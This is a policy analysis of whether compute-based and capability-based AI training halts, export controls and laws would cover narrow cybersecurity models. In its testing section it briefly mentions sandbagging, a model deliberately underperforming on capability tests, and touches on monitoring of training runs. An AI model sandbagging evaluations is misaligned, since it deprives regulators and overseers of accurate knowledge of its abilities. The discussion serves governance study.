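People may call a model small because it has few parameters, uses few of them at a time, or took little compute to train. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number it uses at a time largely determines how much compute it takes to run.

Gpt-oss-120b, the main teacher for Antares, is small in only one of these senses. Its roughly 117 billion parameters are divided into groups, and it uses only a few groups for each token. This leaves 5.1 billion parameters active at a time, fewer than in Foundation-Sec-8B. Yet its training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times as much as Llama 3.1-8B. To reach that figure under 6ND, OpenAI would have had to train the model on about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times Meta's total. Either the estimate is too high or much of the compute went into work that the formula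 doesn't measure well, such as reinforcement learning.

Narrow models can also be large. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, describe two security models from their own company, SuperIntel, one for attack and one for defence. Both started from an open model with 80 billion parameters, ten times as many as Foundation-Sec-8B. Even so, the defence model runs on a single high-end chip.

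### Three ways to count

Anyone who sets a compute limit has to decide whose training counts towards it. *WardenSight-1B* is a model for finding flaws in WordPress plugins. Its developer fine-tuned Antares-1B, which Cisco had made from IBM's Granite 4.0 1B. If only the last stage of training counts, the total includes the WordPress fine-tuning but not the training Cisco and IBM did. This total is easy for a developer to record, and it measures the compute that developer used. But it is a poor measure of what the finished model can do, and a developer could keep it low by splitting one long run into several stages.

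The total could instead include the base model and every later stage. This better reflects how much training went into the model, but it hardly distinguishes between models built on the same base. A version of Llama 3.1-8B trained to write poems would have almost the same total as Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model built on the same base.

| Model | Size and method | Last stage only (FLOP) | Base plus later stages (FLOP) |
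|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 8 billion; continued training | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 8 billion; further training of the model above | Unknown | At least 7.2 × 10²³ |
| VulnLLM-R | 7 billion; distillation | Unknown; under 3 × 10¹⁹ for one pass through the code samples | About 8 × 10²³ |
| FineSec, Llama 3.1-8B version | 8 billion; distillation | Unknown; perhaps 8 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
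| Antares-3B | 3 billion; distillation, then reinforcement learning | Unknown; 8 × 10²¹ if it took a month | Unknown |
| SuperIntel's defence model | 80 billion; post-training on generated examples | Unknown | Unknown |

The total for VulnLLM-R assumes its base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gives for the Qwen2.5 family. In the four rows with a total, the base model accounts for nearly all the compute, so uncertainty about the last training stage barely changes those totals. That uncertainty would matter a great deal under a rule that counted only the last stage, although even the guess for Antares that assumes a month of training is far below the compute used to pre-train Llama 3.1-8B.

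Counting the teachers' training compute as well would raise some totals sharply. gpt-oss-120b alone would bring Antares-3B to at least 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One reason to count it is that the student got some of its skill from the teacher's training. But OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4o or o3, so nobody outside the company could calculate the totals for FineSec or VulnLLM-R. The method would also add the same amount to a student's total whether it learned from ten of a teacher's answers or ten million. A compromise would be to count only the compute the teacher used to write those answers, which the developer could at least estimate for an open-weight teacher.

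### What each route needs from larger models

A detector trained from scratch needs only labelled code, not a base model or a teacher model. Continued training starts from an existing base model. Cisco used other companies' models to help sort its text, but only for simple yes-or-no judgements that people could have made, though more slowly.

Distillation needs a base model and a teacher model, but the teacher doesn't have to be at the frontier. Nie and colleagues chose open-weight models for most of the teaching to show that such models could train a student that beat commercial ones. They used o3 only for the last step, because it was better at using tools. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that already sometimes succeeds at the task, and Cisco had to use a teacher to get its models to that point.

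Dahiya and colleagues think developers mainly lack complete records of security tests, including the many failed attempts, to use as training data. They propose that models generate these records by practising on purpose-built test applications. SuperIntel would benefit if customers believed that specialised data mattered more than scale, but the proposal is plausible. If it worked, developers would depend less on stronger teacher models.

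A halt on frontier training would leave existing base and teacher models available, but developers might have to wait longer for better base models. When Nie and colleagues replaced their base model with Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size, the F1 score rose from 0.730 to 0.798 on Python and from 0.601 to 0.649 on C and C++, but fell slightly on Java. On Python, the newer model also outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model from the older family, which scored 0.754.

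A halt's effect on small base models like Qwen3-8B depends partly on how their makers train them. Vijay and colleagues note that Alibaba's recipe for the Qwen3 family includes distilling stronger models into weaker ones. If Alibaba could no longer train stronger models, its small models would probably improve more slowly, even if the halt didn't cover them.

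## Would a limit on training compute cover them?

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty's main limits are in FLOP, so the compute estimates in the last section are enough to work out which narrow security models it would cover.

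No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They mention cyberattacks as one of several lesser risks that a halt would also reduce, but they did not choose the limits with security tools in mind.

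### The limits

Article IV of the draft divides training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer can train a model without asking or telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and wait for approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training.
- For post-training, the ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

The server with eight H100 chips from the last section would need about 36 days to reach 10²² FLOP, a year to reach 10²³ and ten years to reach 10²⁴. At the rental prices given there, a developer could spend $14,000 to $28,000 before needing anyone's approval.

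Models that exist before the agreement starts could stay in use, whatever their size. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* would also let people post-train them, up to the 10²³ FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They think governments could not stop people from using these models, since many are open-weight, but could stop large modifications.

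The limits would not cover fuzzers and static analysers either, even if these tools count as AI. Article II defines AI broadly enough to include systems that take actions in "cyber domains", and Scher and colleagues admit that the definition may be too broad. But the limits in Article IV apply only to training, which the draft defines as optimising a model's parameters, and these tools have none.

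### How the draft counts compute

The draft uses roughly the smaller of the last section's two main totals for a specialised model, the one that leaves out the base model. Article II defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, and it treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The 10²³ limit then applies to that new run.

OpenAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, five times the level at which the draft bans new models. A security firm could still download that model and train it further, and the draft would count only the compute the firm added. If the draft also counted the base model's compute, the firm would exceed the limit before it began training. A firm that fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, whose base training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would then need approval for even the smallest change.

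In distillation, the teacher model's compute probably doesn't count toward the limit, because writing out answers doesn't change any parameters. Counting it would make no difference for VulnLLM-R, the university model that learned from written analyses of code. Its main teachers used roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write those analyses, about 4% of what the draft allows without approval.

The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning probably count toward the total, because they are part of the training run. A developer also cannot lower the total by switching to less precise arithmetic, because the draft counts either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

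The wording is less clear for models trained in several successive runs, as Antares and the WordPress model made from it were. Article II has no rule for adding up the compute from these runs, although Scher and colleagues elsewhere describe the limits as applying to "total training FLOP". A final treaty would need to settle this, but it hardly matters for small models, because all the stages after pre-training would usually total less than 10²² FLOP.

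### What fits below each limit

Under the 6ND estimate, a developer can find the largest permitted amount of training data by dividing the limit by six times the number of active parameters. For an eight-billion-parameter model and the 10²² limit, this gives

10²² ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 208 billion tokens.

Cisco could have trained Foundation-Sec-8B on 41 times as much text without needing approval. A developer could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. Small detectors trained from scratch are even further below it. Training the 10-million-parameter example from the last section takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute allowed without approval.

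| Active parameters | Tokens below 10²² FLOP (no approval) | Tokens below 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban starts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 5.1 billion (gpt-oss-120b) | 327 billion | 3.3 trillion |
| 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 18 billion | 93 billion | 926 billion |
| 80 billion | 21 billion | 208 billion |

The last row would apply to SuperIntel's two security models only if they used all 80 billion of their parameters for every token. Even then, SuperIntel could train each model without approval on four times as many tokens as Cisco used. So a fairly large narrow model can stay in the free zone.

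Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster, at about ten operations per parameter for each token on the last section's assumptions. A three-billion-parameter model could still make around 20 million attempts of 16,000 tokens each before reaching 10²² FLOP. If Cisco's training of Antares took a month on one eight-chip server, it would also have needed no approval, though it would have used 80% of the allowance. A run of five and a half weeks at the same speed would have needed approval.

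Cisco ended up with so little usable security text that few developers seem likely to reach 10²² FLOP through continued training. A developer is more likely to reach the limit through reinforcement learning or by training on large amounts of text written by other models, because neither depends on how much people have published about security.

Scher and colleagues defend the free zone partly by observing that models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. This argument is reasonable for models trained from scratch but much weaker for a specialised version of gpt-oss-120b, which would include 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of earlier training however little the firm added. The draft permits such a model because its base is already public, and does not require anyone to show that the result is harmless.

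### New base models

The draft affects narrow security models more through their future base models than through the specialised training. A company would need approval to train a new model like Llama 3.1-8B on the same 15 trillion tokens. If it used more than about 21 trillion tokens, the training run would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and would not be allowed.

Without approval, a company could train an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch on at most 208 billion tokens, about 1.4% of what Meta used. With today's methods, the result would probably be a poor starting point for security work. Security firms would therefore have good reason to keep using base models from before the halt, and any new base models would depend on someone else's approval.

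### Getting approval

For a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to report all the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's international regulator. Inspectors from both the United States and China would visit the training facility, and each side would have to approve the run in writing. The regulator could ask for copies of the model during and after training. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause that run or a whole class of runs.

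A security company might find these conditions harder to accept than most developers would, because its training data could include flaws that nobody has fixed yet or records of tests on its customers' systems. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, and the regulator would log who had looked at the data. But American companies would still have to show their data to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies to American officials. Many security companies would presumably keep their training runs below 10²² FLOP to avoid this.

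Approved runs could use only techniques on a list kept by the regulator. The list would cover model designs, ways of producing training data, reinforcement-learning algorithms and other methods that change a model's parameters. MIRI expects the list to include methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. Ordinary distillation would then be allowed, but a new way of scoring a model's attempts to find a flaw might not be, even if a company wanted it only for security work.

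An alternative version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, is easier on applicants. It has the same FLOP limits, but a run can go ahead if the regulator, here called the ISIA, does not respond within 30 days. Under the other version, a security company could be waiting for two signatures. The ISIA can extend the 30-day period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. This version does not mention a list of techniques or visits by inspectors from the two countries.

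### Exceptions

The regulator could also make exceptions for some uses. Scher and colleagues list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with other activities that the regulator's director-general considers safe. The United States and China, the first members of the governing council, could each veto an exception. In the alternative version, an exception would instead need a two-thirds vote of the council.

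An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a smaller one. Security is not on the list of exceptions, and the director-general could add it only after judging that training a better vulnerability finder is safe. That would be harder to justify than an exception for medical technology, because an attacker could use the same model to find flaws to exploit. An exception for a model that only drafts patches would be easier to justify.

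Without an exception, a good purpose does not excuse a developer who exceeds the limits. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above them is an attempt to build superintelligence, and that would include a company that used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune a patching model.

### Limits on research

The 10²² threshold determines which training runs need approval, but Article VIII's restrictions on research apply to small projects too. They cover better methods for training general-purpose AI if those methods would significantly advance it towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. The article permits work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Security isn't among the article's examples, but it fits the general description.

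A firm that applied a known training method to security data would almost certainly be free to continue, but a firm that invented a new method might not be. If the hints that Nie and colleagues gave VulnLLM-R's teacher models helped only with finding flaws in code, developing them would count as application research. If the same method worked just as well for mathematics or planning, it might help others train capable general models more cheaply.

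The regulator's research division would decide such cases. It could ban a restricted project or class it as "controlled", which would require the developer to let the division monitor the work. A ban would also apply to publishing and teaching the research. Scher and colleagues want narrow restrictions, but their notes on Article VIII describe a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. That is considerably broader than the article itself, and much of the published work on narrow security models could be covered by the notes but not by the article.

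Work on harnesses is also hard to classify. The list of approved techniques does not apply to it, because a harness doesn't change a model's parameters. But the notes extend the research ban to advances in how finished models run, so the ban might still cover a general-purpose harness. A harness built only for searching code would more plausibly count as an application.

### The chip rule

Article V also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the government has declared to the regulator, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A security firm could keep two servers with eight H100s each in its office without exceeding the limit, but a third would put it over.

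The rule controls where chips are and who monitors them, so a firm with three servers could still train small models. But it would also apply to many firms that own no chips, because Article II counts chips in the same place as one group, so a rented server in a large commercial data centre would be part of a monitored cluster. The five-person firm from the first section could fine-tune its model on its few rented chips without approval, but inspectors might be monitoring the machines.

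Article VII could leave a data centre with few machines suitable for even a permitted training run. It lets the regulator restrict the connections between chips so that they can run models but cannot easily train large ones, and order chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot reliably check their use. The draft leaves such details to the regulator, which could reserve some machines for small-scale training.

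### Changing the thresholds

The free zone could change in size. If the director-general thought that waiting would create a security risk, he or she could change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require the governing council's approval. In principle, the regulator could respond quickly to a dangerous narrow security model.

Lowering the compute threshold would be a clumsy response, however. The regulator would have to cut it from 10²² FLOP by a factor of more than 40 to require approval for a run like Cisco's on Foundation-Sec-8B. A translation or poetry model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, would then need approval too. FineSec's training run, at perhaps 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, still would not.

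MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly. It chose to limit compute instead because developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. MIRI acknowledges that compute tracks capability only roughly, and that the effect of post-training compute is especially uncertain. Narrow security models get most of their specialisation from post-training.

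### Other treaty proposals

Earlier proposals, from 2023 onwards, set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The lowest came from a 2023 treaty draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, which proposed a global cap on training compute and an annual meeting to review it.

At 10²¹ FLOP, that cap would be a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. Cisco's work on Foundation-Sec-8B used about a quarter of the cap, so it would still be allowed. A month of training for Antares would use eight times the cap. If the cap also counted the compute used to train the base model, nearly every language model in the last section would exceed it, because Meta used 720 times the cap to train Llama 3.1-8B. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether such thresholds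 should include compute used after pre-training.

Their own proposal is a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development only if the risks were unacceptable. Since the treaty is about advanced general-purpose AI, it presumably wouldn't cover a function-labelling detector. A security model built on a general-purpose base is harder to place, because that again depends on whether the base's compute counts.

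Some 2026 proposals set their scope by company instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their compute to run models. If that rule covered OpenAI, the company could not train even a tiny security model, though MIRI's draft would allow it. The five-person firm could keep training unless the rule covered it too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law Anthropic's chief executive proposed would apply only to frontier companies.

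A rule enforced by on-site inspectors could restrict post-training in more detail than a FLOP threshold does. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies with access to code, messages and records of chip use. They could probably verify limits on particular kinds of post-training, including security training if the agreement named it, but only at the companies they inspected.

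### Stopping the supply of training chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would change which chips are made. Three of them, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in Mint that factories would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. The professors call this a "hardwired pause" and think it could last a decade or more.

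Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* quotes two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, on the details. The new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. As they gradually replaced existing training chips, governments would find and register most of the old ones and check that their owners were not using them for training. The researchers are worried about runs on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, which Fithian says probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

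Fine-tuning a security model takes a tiny fraction of that, but it needs some of the same chip operations. Neither account gives a size below which training would remain unrestricted. The professors concede in Mint that someone training a small model on a single computer might be impossible to detect. They call that person an "evader", which suggests they would not automatically permit small-scale training. They also propose internationally supervised "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared projects. A security laboratory might qualify, though a small company selling a scanner seems less likely to.

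The new chips could also make it harder to use a trained narrow model. Holliday says manufacturers could make the chips run only approved models. One design would build an approved model's parameters permanently into the chip. Fine-tuning changes some of those parameters or adds new ones, so a firm could not simply load its fine-tuned model onto such a chip. This would not affect ordinary fuzzers and static analysers, which do not need AI chips.

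The hardwired pause could therefore restrict narrow security models more than MIRI's draft would, even though it targets the frontier. A firm with working training chips would notice little at first, unless inspectors stopped it from using them, but would have more difficulty as the old chips disappeared.

### Existing law

Compute thresholds also appear in laws that do not halt training. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as having "systemic risk". California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above these thresholds must, for example, assess risks and publish information, but they do not need permission to train.

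SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Even so, Foundation-Sec-8B is at less than a hundredth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a model based on gpt-oss-120b is at about a twentieth. But if someone released an open-weight model above the threshold, then on a literal reading a small firm that fine-tuned it for security would have a frontier model too, however little compute it had added.

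Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-8B, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times what Cisco used to make Foundation-Sec-8B. Almost anyone who fine-tunes a language model into a narrow security model would be far below the threshold.

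Running a finished model takes no training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on running a finished model. A ban that used either law's definition, with the same threshold and method of counting compute, would stop some frontier training but would not affect today's narrow security models.

### Coverage by type of model

In the table below, "free" means the developer or user needs no permission under that rule, although other duties may apply. Entries for the draft agreement assume the regulator has made no exceptions and the work involves no restricted research.

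| Tool or model | Draft agreement (MIRI, 2025) | Compute cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | Chip-production pause (2026) | EU AI Act and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer or ordinary static analyser | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Existing model, used without further training | Free | Unclear | Unclear | Free if approved | Free |
| Small detector trained from scratch | Free | Free | Free | Unclear | Free |
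| Foundation-Sec-8B | Free | Free if the base does not count; otherwise banned | Unclear | Unclear | Free |
| Antares-3B, if training took a month | Free | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Free |
| Existing model with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP of security training | Needs approval | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Free |
| Existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP of security training | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Free |
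| New base model like Llama 3.1-8B | Needs approval | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Free |
| New frontier model | Banned | Banned | Needs to pass audits | Banned in effect | Free, with safety and reporting duties |

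## Would a limit on cyber capability cover them?

A halt could instead apply to any model able to carry out certain attacks, however little compute its developer used. The five-person firm would then have to stop if its small model could carry out those attacks, while a company training an enormous translation model could continue. Whether the rule covered narrow security models would depend on which attacks it listed and how models were tested.

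### OpenAI's Critical and High levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is that, with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI is concerned that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by breaking into military or industrial systems.

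A model that only locates flaws meets very little of this definition. If the firm's model reports the missing length check in the thermometer's code, and nobody knew about the flaw, the model has identified a zero-day vulnerability. It hasn't developed an exploit, because it can't write the message that takes over the device. Even if it could, one thermometer is not "many" systems, and probably not a critical one. The model also can't plan or carry out an attack.

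Most of the narrow models described so far find, label or classify flaws, so a halt limited to Critical models would not cover them. SuperIntel's attack model is meant to do more, so its developer would have to test it.

The High level is easier to reach. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, "including" by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Both examples require more than finding flaws, but the word "including" means that other bottlenecks could count, and finding flaws could be one of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* words the level differently and also includes models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which a good flaw finder might well do.

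A halt set at High could therefore cover some models that only locate flaws, but people would disagree a lot about which ones. It would also cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI assessed as High before Astra. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at this level, not a halt.

OpenAI also uses a simpler kind of threshold internally. It says that since August it has required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher". Comparing a new model with a named older one works well enough for general-purpose models, but the comparison is much less clear for a specialist that beats Sol at finding memory errors and does worse at everything else.

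### The model or the whole system?

The same model can look harmless in one test and dangerous in another. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a certain flaw in 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually conclude that it can't do the job. But a harness can run the model 50 times and check each attempt automatically, by seeing whether the target program carries out a harmless command. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

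1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model often makes the same error in analyzing a program on every attempt. Still, a rule that set the limit at a 50% success rate would need to specify the number of attempts, since 14 attempts would be enough to take this model over the limit.

A weak model can also be part of a strong system. Team Atlanta's tuned model, with three billion parameters, only picked out relevant code, but it was part of the system that won DARPA's contest. OpenAI's definition refers to a "tool-augmented model" and doesn't specify what counts as a tool. A fuzzer surely counts, and if another model does too, a tiny model that passed every request on to Astra would be Critical, even though it contributed nothing.

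A regulator could try to avoid these problems by testing the model alone, with source code and written questions but no tools. This would be cheap and easy to repeat, but it would miss models that need to look things up or run code. VulnLLM-R found its 15 new vulnerabilities with the help of a program that fetched the relevant code, so a test without that program would understate what the model can do. The test could also wrongly flag harmless models, because a model might describe a convincing attack from its memory of published examples and then fail on a real system where one detail is different.

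Another option is to test every model in the same harness, with file search, a debugger, a fuzzer and a fixed number of attempts. That makes scores easier to compare, but it favours models that suit the harness. Cisco trained Antares to use particular search commands, and it might do badly with others. An attacker could also have a better harness than the regulator.

The standard harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the fuzzer finds a flaw without the model's help, any model in the harness will seem to have found it. The tester can correct for this by running the harness again with a very weak model and counting only what the tested model adds. The Preparedness Framework uses a similar baseline for biological weapons but not for its cyber levels. Its High level for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021.

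Testing the complete product comes closest to testing what a customer or a thief would have, and it would catch several mediocre models that attack well together. But a regulator couldn't tell from the result whose training to stop. A halt on every model in a dangerous product would include a small model that only ranks files, even though the developer could replace that model with a list of risky functions. A company that built the product on another company's frontier model might have no training to stop.

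A product test could also miss a capable model inside a restricted product. For example, a company might sell a flaw finder whose harness never lets the model run code. If the weights are public, anyone can move the model into a more permissive harness. Improving a harness also requires no training, so a product could cross the threshold over a weekend with no training run for the halt to stop.

OpenAI's method is a compromise, and probably the best of these for a halt. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best harnesses available. It treats the result as a lower bound because harnesses keep improving. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers may fine-tune the model first, since outsiders could do the same. Applying this method to every open-weight base model would put much of the regulatory burden on the large company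 releasing the base model and less on the small firm tuning it.

Most small models would still go untested if a treaty copied another part of the framework. When OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model below the High level, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. That is sensible for a company that makes many minor versions of its own models, but it is riskier as a general rule because security firms fine-tune models to make them better at security.

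### Can anyone know before training?

The main argument for a capability limit is that it restricts models based on how dangerous they are. MIRI's compute limits would not stop a firm from using 10²⁰ FLOP to build a model that could break into power stations, but a capability limit would. The patching model that breaks MIRI's rules at 2 × 10²³ FLOP might be well within a limit on attack capability.

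A capability limit also stays effective longer than a compute limit. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At a factor of three, an ability that takes 10²³ FLOP today would take 10²² in about two years, and a developer could then train a model with that ability without approval. MIRI's draft tries to slow this decline by restricting research.

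MIRI replies that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model, and that they could cross a capability limit by accident. Forecasts don't solve this problem. The usual method uses compute to predict how well a model will predict text, but someone still has to work out what that score means for the model's real abilities. The method also assumes that the data and algorithms stay the same. Narrow security models depend on specialized data, so forecasts are likely to be especially poor for them.

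This reply is strong for superintelligence, MIRI's main concern, but weaker for a small security model. If the firm finds after training that its model can build dangerous exploits, it can delete the model and lose perhaps a few hundred dollars of compute. Deleting it would be too late only if someone had already stolen the weights or the firm had published them before testing.

For small models, the number of developers is probably a bigger problem than the timing. Anyone with a few rented chips can fine-tune one, and a regulator would learn about a dangerous result only if the developer tested for and reported it. Testing also takes effort. Even with full access to Astra and its own security experts, OpenAI took 25 days to go from announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level to making a formal finding.

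A screening test would reduce the work. OpenAI starts with automated tests with preset warning scores, and can follow them with closer study by experts. A regulator could similarly start by checking whether a small model in a good harness can build any working exploit. Most models that only label functions would presumably fail, and their developers could continue. A model might do worse in a test than in real use, possibly on purpose. The framework calls this sandbagging and suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

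OpenAI's more recent proposal partly answers the objection about timing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). A developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during training and stop at the limit. Pachocki did not suggest a figure. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

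Such a limit would still fit narrow security models poorly. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Several of the security models described earlier got much of their skill from that kind of training.

### The Wassenaar precedent

Governments have already tried to regulate security tools by their function. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". The main target was spyware that governments use against individuals, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*.

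The new entries covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They also covered the "technology" required to develop intrusion software, which in export law includes technical know-how. Members then had to put the entries into their own laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, published the US proposal in May 2015 as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

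That proposal covered much more than spyware. It included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as well as penetration-testing products that used intrusion software. Security staff use penetration-testing products to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. Exports to every country except Canada would have needed a licence, with very few exceptions. The Bureau would normally have refused licences for items with zero-day exploit capabilities, and it could have asked applicants for the relevant source code.

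Suppose an American researcher finds the flaw in the thermometer, which a German company makes. To show that the flaw is serious, the researcher writes an overlong message that takes control of the device, and then writes an explanation of how the message works. Under the 2015 text, sending that explanation to Germany could have required a licence. If it did, the company would have had to wait for a government decision before it could fix its product, and its customers would have stayed exposed until then.

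The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether the proposed rule would harm legitimate research, and it received almost 300 comments. The Bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) gives the main complaints: many commenters found the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, many objected to the burden of licences for legitimate work, and many feared that the control on know-how could cripple security research. The United States dropped the proposal and returned to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate.

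In December 2017 the members published narrower wording. The entries for equipment and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, to concentrate on tools that people can use maliciously. They excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates authorised by the system's owner or administrator. Most importantly for researchers, the controls on know-how no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so the American researcher could now send the explanation to Germany.

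The US rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in January 2022, about eight years after the original agreement. It added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception restricts exports to government customers in many countries and to private customers in fewer. Nobody may use it if they have reason to know the item will be used to break into a system without its owner's permission.

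The Bureau expected only about 170 extra licence applications a year, an estimate that was partly guesswork because it had no export figures for the new intrusion-software entries. But the law firm DLA Piper warned in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each export that it would be useful for only a narrow subset of exports.

A capability limit for AI would cover a different set of systems, as the table shows. The last column is based on the assumption that the US rule treats a model as software, which is uncertain.

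| Tool or model | Halt at Critical | Halt at High | US export rule (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
| Model that only locates flaws | Outside | Arguable | Probably outside |
| Model that only drafts patches | Outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Model built to write exploits for one kind of program | Probably outside | Arguable | Possibly covered |
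| General-purpose model like Astra | Covered | Covered | Probably outside |

The last two rows differ because the export rule applies to software "specially designed" or modified for certain purposes. OpenAI presumably designed Astra for general use, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it, even though it can do far more damage than a small model that writes exploits. A halt that copied the Wassenaar approach could stop narrow security models without stopping frontier models.

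The export-control precedent is a useful warning about broad wording, but a halt would differ in two ways. Export controls restrict whom a company may supply, but an American firm can still build the tool and sell it at home. A halt would stop the firm from making the model at all, so a badly drawn definition would do more harm. Licensing officers can also consider the buyer and the intended use, which may be unknown while a model is still in training.

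The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would be hard to copy for the same reason. It protects sharing information with people who will fix a flaw. A model trained for that purpose remains available afterwards, and its next user may want to attack the same software. A halt could exempt models that only locate flaws or draft patches, but someone would have to check that they could do nothing more.

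The US rule also does not cover software that its author has published, so it probably would not cover an open-weight model that wrote exploits, even though anyone could download the model. A training halt could cover the same model before its release if the regulator knew that someone was training it.

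## How well do narrow models judge code they are shown?

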